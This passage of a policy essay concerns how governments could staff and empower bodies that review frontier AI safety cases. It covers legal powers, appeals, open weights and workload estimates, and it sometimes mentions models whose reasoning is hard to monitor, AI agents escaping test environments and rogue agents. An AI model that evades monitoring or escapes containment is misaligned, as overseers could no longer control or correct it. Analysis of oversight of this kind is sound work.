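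However, the developer sends the report to the AI Office by the time of release, does not have to wait for an answer, and chooses most of the criteria itself. Martino Lena argues that the office therefore enforces rules using definitions it has little power over. She points out that OpenAI released its model Astra despite reporting that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and relied mainly on the model's alignment. A duty to justify such a decision is useful, but someone with authority still has to judge whether the justification is good enough.

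The American measures ask for less.

| Measure | What it provides for | Anything like a safety case? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large developers publish a safety framework, follow it and report on each new frontier model | No. A summary of the risk assessments is enough |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report a safety incident | No |
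| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual audits from 2028 | Not by itself |
| California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | The state approves private organisations that certify AI systems | Only if the certifier asks for one |
| California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025 | AI auditors enrol with the state, and the public can report misconduct | No |
| The White House accord of September 2026 | Six companies promise internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety | No, and nobody can enforce the promises in court |

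SB 53 is stronger than it looks because it requires large developers to send California's emergency services office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which the public might otherwise never hear about. It also prohibits them from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a misleading safety case could lead to a fine. But a company can meet its reporting duties by listing its tests without arguing that they show its models are safe, and the law gives the state no power to test a model or stop a release.

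New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version follows California's approach and has no such ban.

Audits like those in Illinois could bring in outsiders every year, but a developer with a weak safety framework can pass if auditors check only whether it followed that framework. Under SB 813, a developer could shop around for a lenient certifier. The bill's first draft also gave certified developers some protection against lawsuits, which would have made a lenient certificate valuable. AB 1405 could indirectly help a reviewing body by making it easier to see which auditors have a record of misconduct.

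### The British committee's ten gaps

Britain has no law of this kind. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps:

- No definition of which harms and risks are unacceptable
- No legal right of access to models
- No independent verification of developers' safety claims
- Too little control over training, internal use and containment
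- No required evidence of safety before release
- No compulsory reporting of incidents
- No power to restrict or stop deployment
- Too few safeguards for releases that cannot be reversed
- Inadequate liability for harm and redress for victims
- Too little protection for whistleblowers

The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a statutory regulator separate from AISI. According to a summary by the Society for Computers & Law, the regulator could order independent verification, pause dangerous training and testing, delay or forbid deployment, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to support their safety claims with evidence. A material change in a system's abilities, safeguards or use would lead to a new assessment.

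Under this plan, ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, AISI would supply technical evidence and the regulator would enforce the result. Reviewers would not have to invent their own definition of severe harm, as the DeepMind reviewers had to. The plan would also keep AISI's testers separate from the officials who impose penalties, which may help the testers keep developers' trust. However, the regulator would depend on another organisation for much of its evidence, and would still need enough experts of its own to recognise a poor test.

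Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights also wants a statutory body that can impose sanctions, but wants it to oversee the whole AI supply chain (ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). People could take any complaint about AI to this one body, but it might then have to divide its attention between safety cases for a handful of frontier models and thousands of complaints about ordinary software.

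The government has not committed itself to either plan. In a letter of 23 September, before the business committee reported, the AI minister Narayan (2026) wrote that ministers were keeping the "full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, proposed four guardrails. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* presents them as the basis for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to reach during its G20 presidency in 2027:

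- People keep control of AI, can tell when it is going wrong and can step in
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors

Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, said the principles echoed many in the committee's report. But Burnham did not say who would have the power to step in. His government has asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, so the system is voluntary for now.

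Byrne also told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe, and asked whether the laboratories would accept the principles. Burnham answered that people in the industry had told him intervention was needed (Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). His answer leaves open who would decide a dispute over redactions, which a law could specify.

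### Supervision or "trust but verify"

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Wills argues that officials should have wide discretion over how they use their powers, as bank supervisors do. The law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer accepted supervision. Supervisors could then read internal documents, sit in on meetings and interview staff without first suspecting a violation.

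At first, supervisors might only spread good practice from one developer to another. If they found a serious danger, they could require changes, delay a release or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence. Wills thinks this approach suits AI because nobody can yet write detailed rules that will stay relevant. Supervisors would also see what a company does with models it has not released.

Wills lists serious drawbacks to supervision. Supervisors may make arbitrary decisions, defer too much to companies that could later offer them better-paid jobs, or obstruct useful inventions. Their remit may expand, companies may not know how to comply, and hackers may target the secrets supervisors hold. He believes careful design and good staff can keep these problems manageable.

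*Trust but Verify* (2026), by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a more cautious approach. Under SB 53, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check those claims. Governments can then learn about the risks before deciding on stricter rules. Singer and colleagues see SB 53 as a first step, and want California to strengthen its ability to evaluate models, and to make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents.

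Some of the contributors have a stake in the result. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead the California study that first outlined the approach and now works at Anthropic. Michael Chen has since joined the California office that receives the incident reports.

Supervision and California's SB 53 differ most when a developer openly describes a dangerous plan and has broken no rule. A supervisor could delay the plan, whereas officials under SB 53 could publicise their concern or ask for a new law. The Californian approach is safer when officials are inexperienced or politically motivated, and supervision is safer when a mistake would be irreversible. A government could combine them by relying on disclosure and verification for most decisions and giving supervisors discretion over a few named in law, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model.

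In November 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed principles for legislation. He wanted developers to assess their risks and undergo tests, audits and independent evaluation, and he wanted limits on how fast frontier AI advances (IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*). Such limits would go well beyond SB 53. Anthropic could more easily afford to comply than a new competitor could, which is a reason to examine the details but not to dismiss the idea.

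Amodei also announced that Anthropic would delay the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. This suggests that a leading company can tolerate a short delay. But Anthropic chose how long to wait and will itself judge whether the new safeguards are good enough.

President Trump opposes most of this. He has written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and he accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. A more general argument against broad powers is that officials could use them to control who gets a valuable general-purpose technology, for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. A president who controlled AI without a legal standard could do the same. Legislators can better protect against this by defining the danger narrowly,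 applying the powers only above a stated level of capability, and making them expire after, say, five years unless renewed.

### Appeals

Appeals protect developers from arbitrary decisions, but they can also let a dangerous system keep running until the case is decided. Under British workplace safety law, an employer's appeal suspends an improvement notice until the tribunal decides. But if inspectors see a risk of serious injury, they can issue a prohibition notice to stop the work, which stays in force during an appeal unless the tribunal suspends it. An AI regulator's orders could work the same way.

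A court also has to know which evidence it may consider. In 2013 inspectors judged the corroded stairways to the helideck of a Chevron installation in the North Sea unsafe and issued a prohibition notice. Chevron later had the metal tested, and it was strong enough. Britain's Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that a tribunal may consider such later evidence.

This rule suits AI, where a reviewing body will often have to act before anyone can run the decisive test. It allows a tribunal to cancel a stop that turns out to be unnecessary without finding that the inspectors acted unreasonably. Inspectors who know this may be more willing to act on an honest doubt.

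Before fining a developer, the European Commission must disclose its preliminary findings, show the developer the documents it relies on, and allow at least 21 days for a reply. When the file contains other companies' secrets, the developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read an unredacted version that its own staff cannot see. A similar arrangement would let an AI developer challenge a classified test result.

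Other people have fewer rights. A company that builds products on a frontier model can complain about the model's developer. If the Commission opens proceedings because of the complaint but finds no grounds for a fine, it must let the company comment before closing the proceedings. A national law could extend this right to a public advocate, who could then challenge a lenient decision in court.

Some judicial review covers only whether officials acted lawfully and reasonably, while in a full appeal the question is decided again. A full appeal is fairer to a developer with a safe model, but it gives rich companies another chance to win by outspending the regulator. A good compromise is a small tribunal with technical members that can cancel a decision or send it back with reasons, and that normally finishes within a few weeks.

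### Foreign developers and published weights

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that most of the advanced models are developed by companies based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. A smaller country's strongest source of power over these companies is access to its market. The EU's rules apply to any company that offers a model there, wherever the company is based, and normally require a foreign developer to appoint a representative in the EU. A developer that refuses access or ignores an order risks fines and the loss of its European customers.

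This lever is weaker while a model is still in training or internal use, because the developer can lose only sales of its older products. It is weaker still if the developer's government objects. Bloomberg's reporting suggests that the possible EU proceedings could increase tensions with Washington. A country with a small market should therefore seek agreements under which each government accepts the other's tests and warns the other about incidents. It can also regulate the local companies that build the model into banks, hospitals and power grids.

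Once a developer has published a model's weights, a regulator loses most of its power over the model. A recall order has no practical effect, and a fine punishes the developer without removing the danger. The committee is particularly concerned about Chinese developers, which increasingly publish their weights. The EU exempts many open models from some of its requirements, but not models with systemic risk.

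If the developer is within the government's jurisdiction, the law should require it to get approval before publishing the weights of a dangerous model. If it is not, reviewers can test the model without permission once the weights are published, but they can't see its training data or interview its makers. The government can then warn users, strengthen the systems the model might attack and set conditions for businesses that use it, though none of these measures will stop a determined criminal who already has a copy.

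### Powers for each role

"Recommend" in the table means that another body makes the decision.

| Power | Advisory | Gatekeeping | Challenge | Advocacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Yes, though an agreement may do at first | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the judge if the developer refuses |
| Enter and test | Test by agreement, or by law if developers refuse | Yes, with a court order for surprise visits | Request tests that would settle an objection | Test the model, with the judge settling disputes |
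| Order independent verification | Recommend | Yes | Yes, for a disputed claim | Ask the judge |
| Require an answer or a fix | An answer | Both | An answer | An answer during the hearing |
| Publish | Yes | Yes, with reasons for each decision | Yes, including open objections | Yes, except dangerous details |
| Attach conditions | Recommend | Yes | Recommend | Ask the judge |
| Delay or suspend | Recommend | Yes, subject to a fast appeal | Recommend | Ask the judge, and appeal if refused |
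| Fine | No | Yes, subject to a full appeal | Refer missing answers to a regulator | No |

If another organisation enforces the reviewers' requests, the law should set a deadline for that organisation too. A challenger that has to wait six months for a regulator to act on a missing answer has little influence over a model that will be out of date by then. If an advisory body might later become a gatekeeper, the law should give it the rights to obtain information and to publish from the start, because developers will resist those rights more strongly once the body can also stop a release.

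## Staff, time and cost: a worked design

Legal powers achieve little if a reviewing body has too few people to use them. A country with five frontier developers, each submitting four safety cases a year, would have 20 cases to review annually. The outside review of DeepMind's published case took about four person-months. At that rate, 20 cases would take 80 person-months, or about seven people working full time.

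The body would also have to read confidential evidence and run its own tests. Nobody has measured how much work this adds. If each of these tasks takes as long as reviewing the argument, the effort triples to 12 person-months per case, and the body needs 20 reviewers:

5 developers × 4 cases × 4 person-months × 3 ÷ 12 months = 20

Each number is an assumption, and the table shows how the total changes if one of them is wrong.

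| Assumption | Where it comes from | If instead | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five developers | The imagined country | Eight | 32 |
| Four cases each per year | The imagined country | Six | 30 |
| Four person-months to review the argument | A single review | Two, or six | 10, or 30 |
| Confidential evidence and tests triple the work | A guess | They double it, or multiply it by five | 13, or 33 |
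| One round of review | The DeepMind review had one | A second round takes half as long as the first | 30 |
| Reviewers work 12 months a year | A simplification | Ten months, after leave and training | 24 |

Errors also multiply. With ten working months and a second round, the total is 36.

The four person-months may be too high for an experienced team, since some of the DeepMind reviewers had never worked on a safety case. The tripling is the weakest assumption. Low-budget tests can make a model look less capable than it is, and AISI warned in July 2026 that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). The body therefore needs a budget for computing power as well as staff.

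### Allowing for queues

A reviewer can realistically work ten months a year, so the body needs at least 24 reviewers. A staff of 24 can keep up only if cases arrive evenly. If three developers submit in the same week, at least one will have to wait for its review.

Suppose the reviewers work in teams of five, and each team takes just under three months per case. A formula that the Danish engineer Agner Erlang devised for telephone exchanges gives the average wait before a review starts:

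| Reviewers | Share of time the teams are busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 96% | 13 months |
| 30 | 80% | 5 weeks |
| 35 | 69% | 11 days |

The formula assumes that cases arrive at random and that some take much longer than others. The 13-month queue would take years to build up, and developers could shorten it by booking reviews in advance. Still, a body that hires just enough people for the average workload will fall behind. The design therefore has 30 reviewers in six teams.

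### Review time and release dates

Anthropic announced new Claude models on 9 June, 24 July, and 1, 22 and 28 September 2026. The average gap between announcements was 28 days, and the shortest was six days. A three-month review that began on 9 June would have ended around 9 September, after two more announcements.

If Anthropic kept up that pace, it would announce about 13 releases a year. If five developers announced releases at the same rate and a country required a full safety case for each release, it would need 65 reviewers, even if they all worked 12 months a year.

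The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case worked part-time and could have finished in about three weeks if they had worked full time. The fuller review in this design, with confidential evidence and tests, would still take a team of five almost three months, twice as long as the six-week delay Anthropic chose for itself in November. Larger teams would help only up to a point, because some tests take a fixed time and the reviewers have to check each other's work. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* leaves open whether a quicker cycle is possible.

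Testing alone, without judging a complete argument for safety, can be much faster. AISI published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI's testers took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot.

### Closing the gap

The simplest way to save time is to start before the model is finished, by reviewing the developer's list of dangers, its test plans and its security. If reviewers can do eight of the 12 person-months early, the remaining four will take a team about a month. Some of the early work will be wasted when a developer changes its plans or abandons a model.

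Developers can also reuse arguments. Assurance 2.0, the method the DeepMind reviewers followed, includes "theories", self-contained arguments for particular ways of showing safety. Its inventors think developers could assemble much of a safety case from a library of them. In the power-grid example, the body might examine in depth the argument that certain hacking exercises resemble real attacks, then in later cases check only that the argument's conditions still hold. But a mistake in a reused argument would affect every case that relies on it, so the body should re-examine the most widely used arguments first.

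When a model is updated, the reviewers can limit their review to what has changed. They should compare the updated model with the last version that had a full review, because small changes add up. Five successive updates that each raise a test score by 10 per cent raise it by 61 per cent in total, even though no single increase looks alarming.

Sampling saves the most work, but it also misses the most mistakes. If the body fully reviews a random quarter of the cases, a developer that makes the same mistake in all four of its yearly cases has a 32 per cent chance (0.75⁴) of avoiding a full review. That may be acceptable for minor products, but it is too risky for a model that could help to cause mass casualties. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research organisation, wants regulators to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models (Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement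 Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The body could follow her advice by sampling only the cases for models below a stated level of capability.

The most promising option is a safety case that covers a whole company for six months. In it, the developer argues that any model is safe enough if it meets stated conditions, such as a maximum hacking score, certain safeguards and no publication of weights. Before each release, reviewers check whether the model meets these conditions, and if it doesn't, it needs a new case.

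Suppose a company-wide case takes 18 person-months instead of 12, and each release check takes one person-month. Two company-wide cases a year from each of five developers would take 180 person-months, and checking 65 releases would take another 65 person-months. The total of 245 is close to the original calculation's 240, but it covers 65 releases instead of 20. A team could finish one check in about a week.

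These savings depend on well-chosen limits. Developers have an incentive to describe every new model as within the limits, so the body should run the tests that decide this itself. Under this design, the body reviews company-wide cases, starting during development, and requires a separate full case for publishing a model's weights and for any model outside the limits. If many models need full cases, the body will soon be short of reviewers again.

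### Comparison with real bodies

Besides its 30 reviewers, the body needs about 20 people for early advice, security, computing, law, publishing and management. If each of the 50 costs £200,000 a year, including pension and office space, the staff will cost £10 million a year. Another £10 million for testing brings the annual budget to £20 million. Both £10 million figures are rough guesses.

| Body | Staff | Money per year | Main powers over developers |
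|---|---|---|---|
| The design | 50, including 30 reviewers | £20 million | To demand evidence and answers |
| AISI | About 100 | About £66 million | None |
| The US centre | Less than a third of AISI's | $10 million, plus a temporary loan | None |
| EU AI Office | More than 140, with roughly 35 to 40 on AI safety | Part of the European Commission's budget | To demand evidence, restrict models and impose fines |
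| Office for Nuclear Regulation | About 700 | About £100 million | To grant licences and stop work |

The figure for AISI's budget comes from Mint, which calls AISI the world's best-funded agency for testing advanced models. In October 2026 the British government promised AISI another £120 million (AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). AISI spends more than £600,000 a year per employee. At that rate, the design would cost over £30 million a year, so £20 million may be too low, although AISI's spending also covers a great deal of research that the design leaves out.

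The American centre, called CAISI until the government recently renamed it, has about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million, counting a $10 million loan spread over two years. A bill in Congress would give it $20 million a year, though the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks it will eventually need closer to $100 million (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*).

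*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's safety unit has 36 people, while the commissioner responsible told the European Parliament that it had over 40 (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). In July the Commission announced 38 more people for the AI Office (AP, carried by WTOP News). The research group Pour Demain still considers the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose AI by 2030 (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). That is more than three times as many people as in the design, but the EU supervises many more companies and also enforces rules on other subjects, such as training data.

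The figures for the nuclear regulator are approximate and date from the mid-2020s. The regulator has about 20 people for each of its roughly 35 licensed sites, compared with ten per developer in the design. Nuclear sites need regular physical inspections, which explains some of the difference. Even allowing for that, a staff of 50 does not seem excessive for an industry whose products could cause a catastrophe.

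### Pay and recruitment

The body will probably find it harder to recruit people than to pay for them. Apart from senior leaders, AISI's staff earn up to £145,000 a year, and The New York Times found that many had turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Some described their work as a government "tour of duty". The EU has more rigid salary scales, which have slowed its hiring (Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*). Its safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*.

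Public bodies also compete with one another for staff. One of the safety unit's early recruits came from AISI (Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*). If several countries set up reviewing bodies at once, they would be hiring from the same few hundred people, which is another reason for governments to share test results.

AISI shows that a government can attract experts with interesting work, early access to models and a sense of public duty. But people who join for a tour of duty leave when it ends. If reviewers in this design stay for two years on average, the body must replace 15 of them every year. If each newcomer works at half speed for six months, the body loses almost four reviewers' worth of work each year, or an eighth of its capacity. Three-year stays would reduce the loss to a twelfth.

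Raising reviewers' pay costs little compared with delay. Paying each of the 30 reviewers another £50,000 would cost £1.5 million a year. Hiring five more reviewers would cost about £1 million and cut the average wait by almost four weeks. That is £50,000 per case, which a developer would pay to launch a month earlier. A government that can find 35 good reviewers should therefore hire them, and fund them with a levy whose amount does not depend on their findings.

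Conflicts of interest make recruitment even harder. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded AISI and now chairs it, had invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. Anthropic's value has since risen greatly, and he called the decision "expensive". Few candidates can afford to give up that much, so the body should tell them its rules on shares before they apply.

### Dividing the four roles

The design gives the challenge role to the six review teams. Four of the 20 other staff advise developers on planning their safety cases. A separate panel acts as gatekeeper. It has five part-time members, its own small staff and its own founding law. For perhaps two decisions a year, such as whether to publish a powerful model's weights, the panel pays an outside team to argue that the release is dangerous. The panel and the outside teams might add £3.5 million to the budget.

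Of the body's roles, advising and gatekeeping conflict most. Suppose an adviser tells the developer in the power-grid example that it can start monitoring its business customers after the launch. Six months later, the same adviser has to decide whether the safety case is good enough. The adviser could not reject it without admitting to bad advice, and the developer could fairly complain that it had followed that advice. In this design, advisers therefore take no part in reviewing the case, and they keep a written record of their recommendations that the reviewers and the panel can read.

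| Roles in the same hands | What goes wrong | How the design avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory and gatekeeping | The adviser approves their own suggestions | A separate panel decides |
| Advisory and challenge | The adviser goes easy on a plan they helped to write | Different people do each job within one body |
| Challenge and gatekeeping | Reviewers judge whether the developer has answered their own objections | The panel decides which objections should stop a release |
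| Challenge and advocacy | Reviewers keep an objection alive after a good answer because they want to win | An outside team makes the case for danger |
| Advocacy and gatekeeping | The judge has already taken a side | The outside team has no vote |

A single body would be simpler. It could pay for one secure computer system, and developers would have to answer each question only once. Combining the work matters in a small country, where four organisations might be competing for the same 30 experts. The design therefore keeps advice and challenge in one organisation but gives them to different people, which removes most of the conflict between the two jobs. Gatekeeping needs a separate organisation, because a chief executive in charge of both the reviewers and the panel could press the reviewers to drop an objection.

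Separating the experts from the decision-maker also has a drawback, because the decision-maker can ignore them. CAISI seems to have tested Fable 5 days before the US government restricted it, but Transformer concludes that CAISI's findings had little influence on what happened. In this design, the panel must reply in writing to the reviewers' main findings before it decides.

The US government has tried to solve this problem by bringing the centre closer to the people who decide. In October it was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The move could give their work more influence and perhaps more money. Critics told AP they feared officials would alter or mute findings to please the industry. By then the centre had stopped publishing its assessments, so outsiders would struggle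 to tell if this happened.

Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, has suggested another division of work, in which independent auditors report to company boards while the government checks compliance and enforces the law (MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). This would save public money, but officials would depend on what the boards passed on. If a country adopts this approach, auditors should send their reports to the government and the board at the same time.

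Investigating accidents should also be someone else's job, because the reviewers may have missed a warning. Britain is moving this way. Its 2026 budget set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, separate from the new money for AISI (Professional Security's *Budget comments*).

### Measuring whether the body works

The body should publish five measures every year. Each can mislead if the body tries to improve it for its own sake.

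| Measure | What to count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decision | The typical time and the slowest tenth, with time spent waiting for the developer shown separately | The body can look fast by returning difficult cases |
| Cases returned | Those returned as incomplete within two weeks, and those returned after a full review | The number falls when developers improve, but also when reviewers become lenient |
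| Objections answered | The share that led to a new test, a stronger safeguard or a narrower claim | Reviewers can raise easy objections |
| Staff moves to industry | Leavers who join a developer within two years, and whether they had reviewed it | A low number may mean that developers do not want the body's staff |
| Incidents that an accepted case had ruled out | Events on a list written when the panel accepted the case | A low number may mean that nobody was looking |

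With only 20 cases a year, most changes in these numbers will mean little. If the body returns five cases one year and eight the next, the difference could easily be chance. A five-year trend and a close look at each unusual case are more informative.

Incidents matter most, but they are the hardest to learn from. When the panel accepts a case, it should write down what the developer has claimed will not happen, for example that no agent will escape from its test environment. Otherwise people may argue after an incident about what the case covered. If none of 20 accepted cases leads to such an incident, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 15 per cent (3/20). After 100 cases without an incident, it could still be as high as about 3 per cent.

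The body therefore can't wait for disasters to find out whether it works, so it should also count near misses, such as an attack that got past one safeguard before another stopped it. It should publish how many deliberately planted faults its reviewers catch, with an outside auditor choosing the faults and compiling the results. If decisions become faster while reviewers catch fewer planted faults, the body is saving time by reviewing less carefully.
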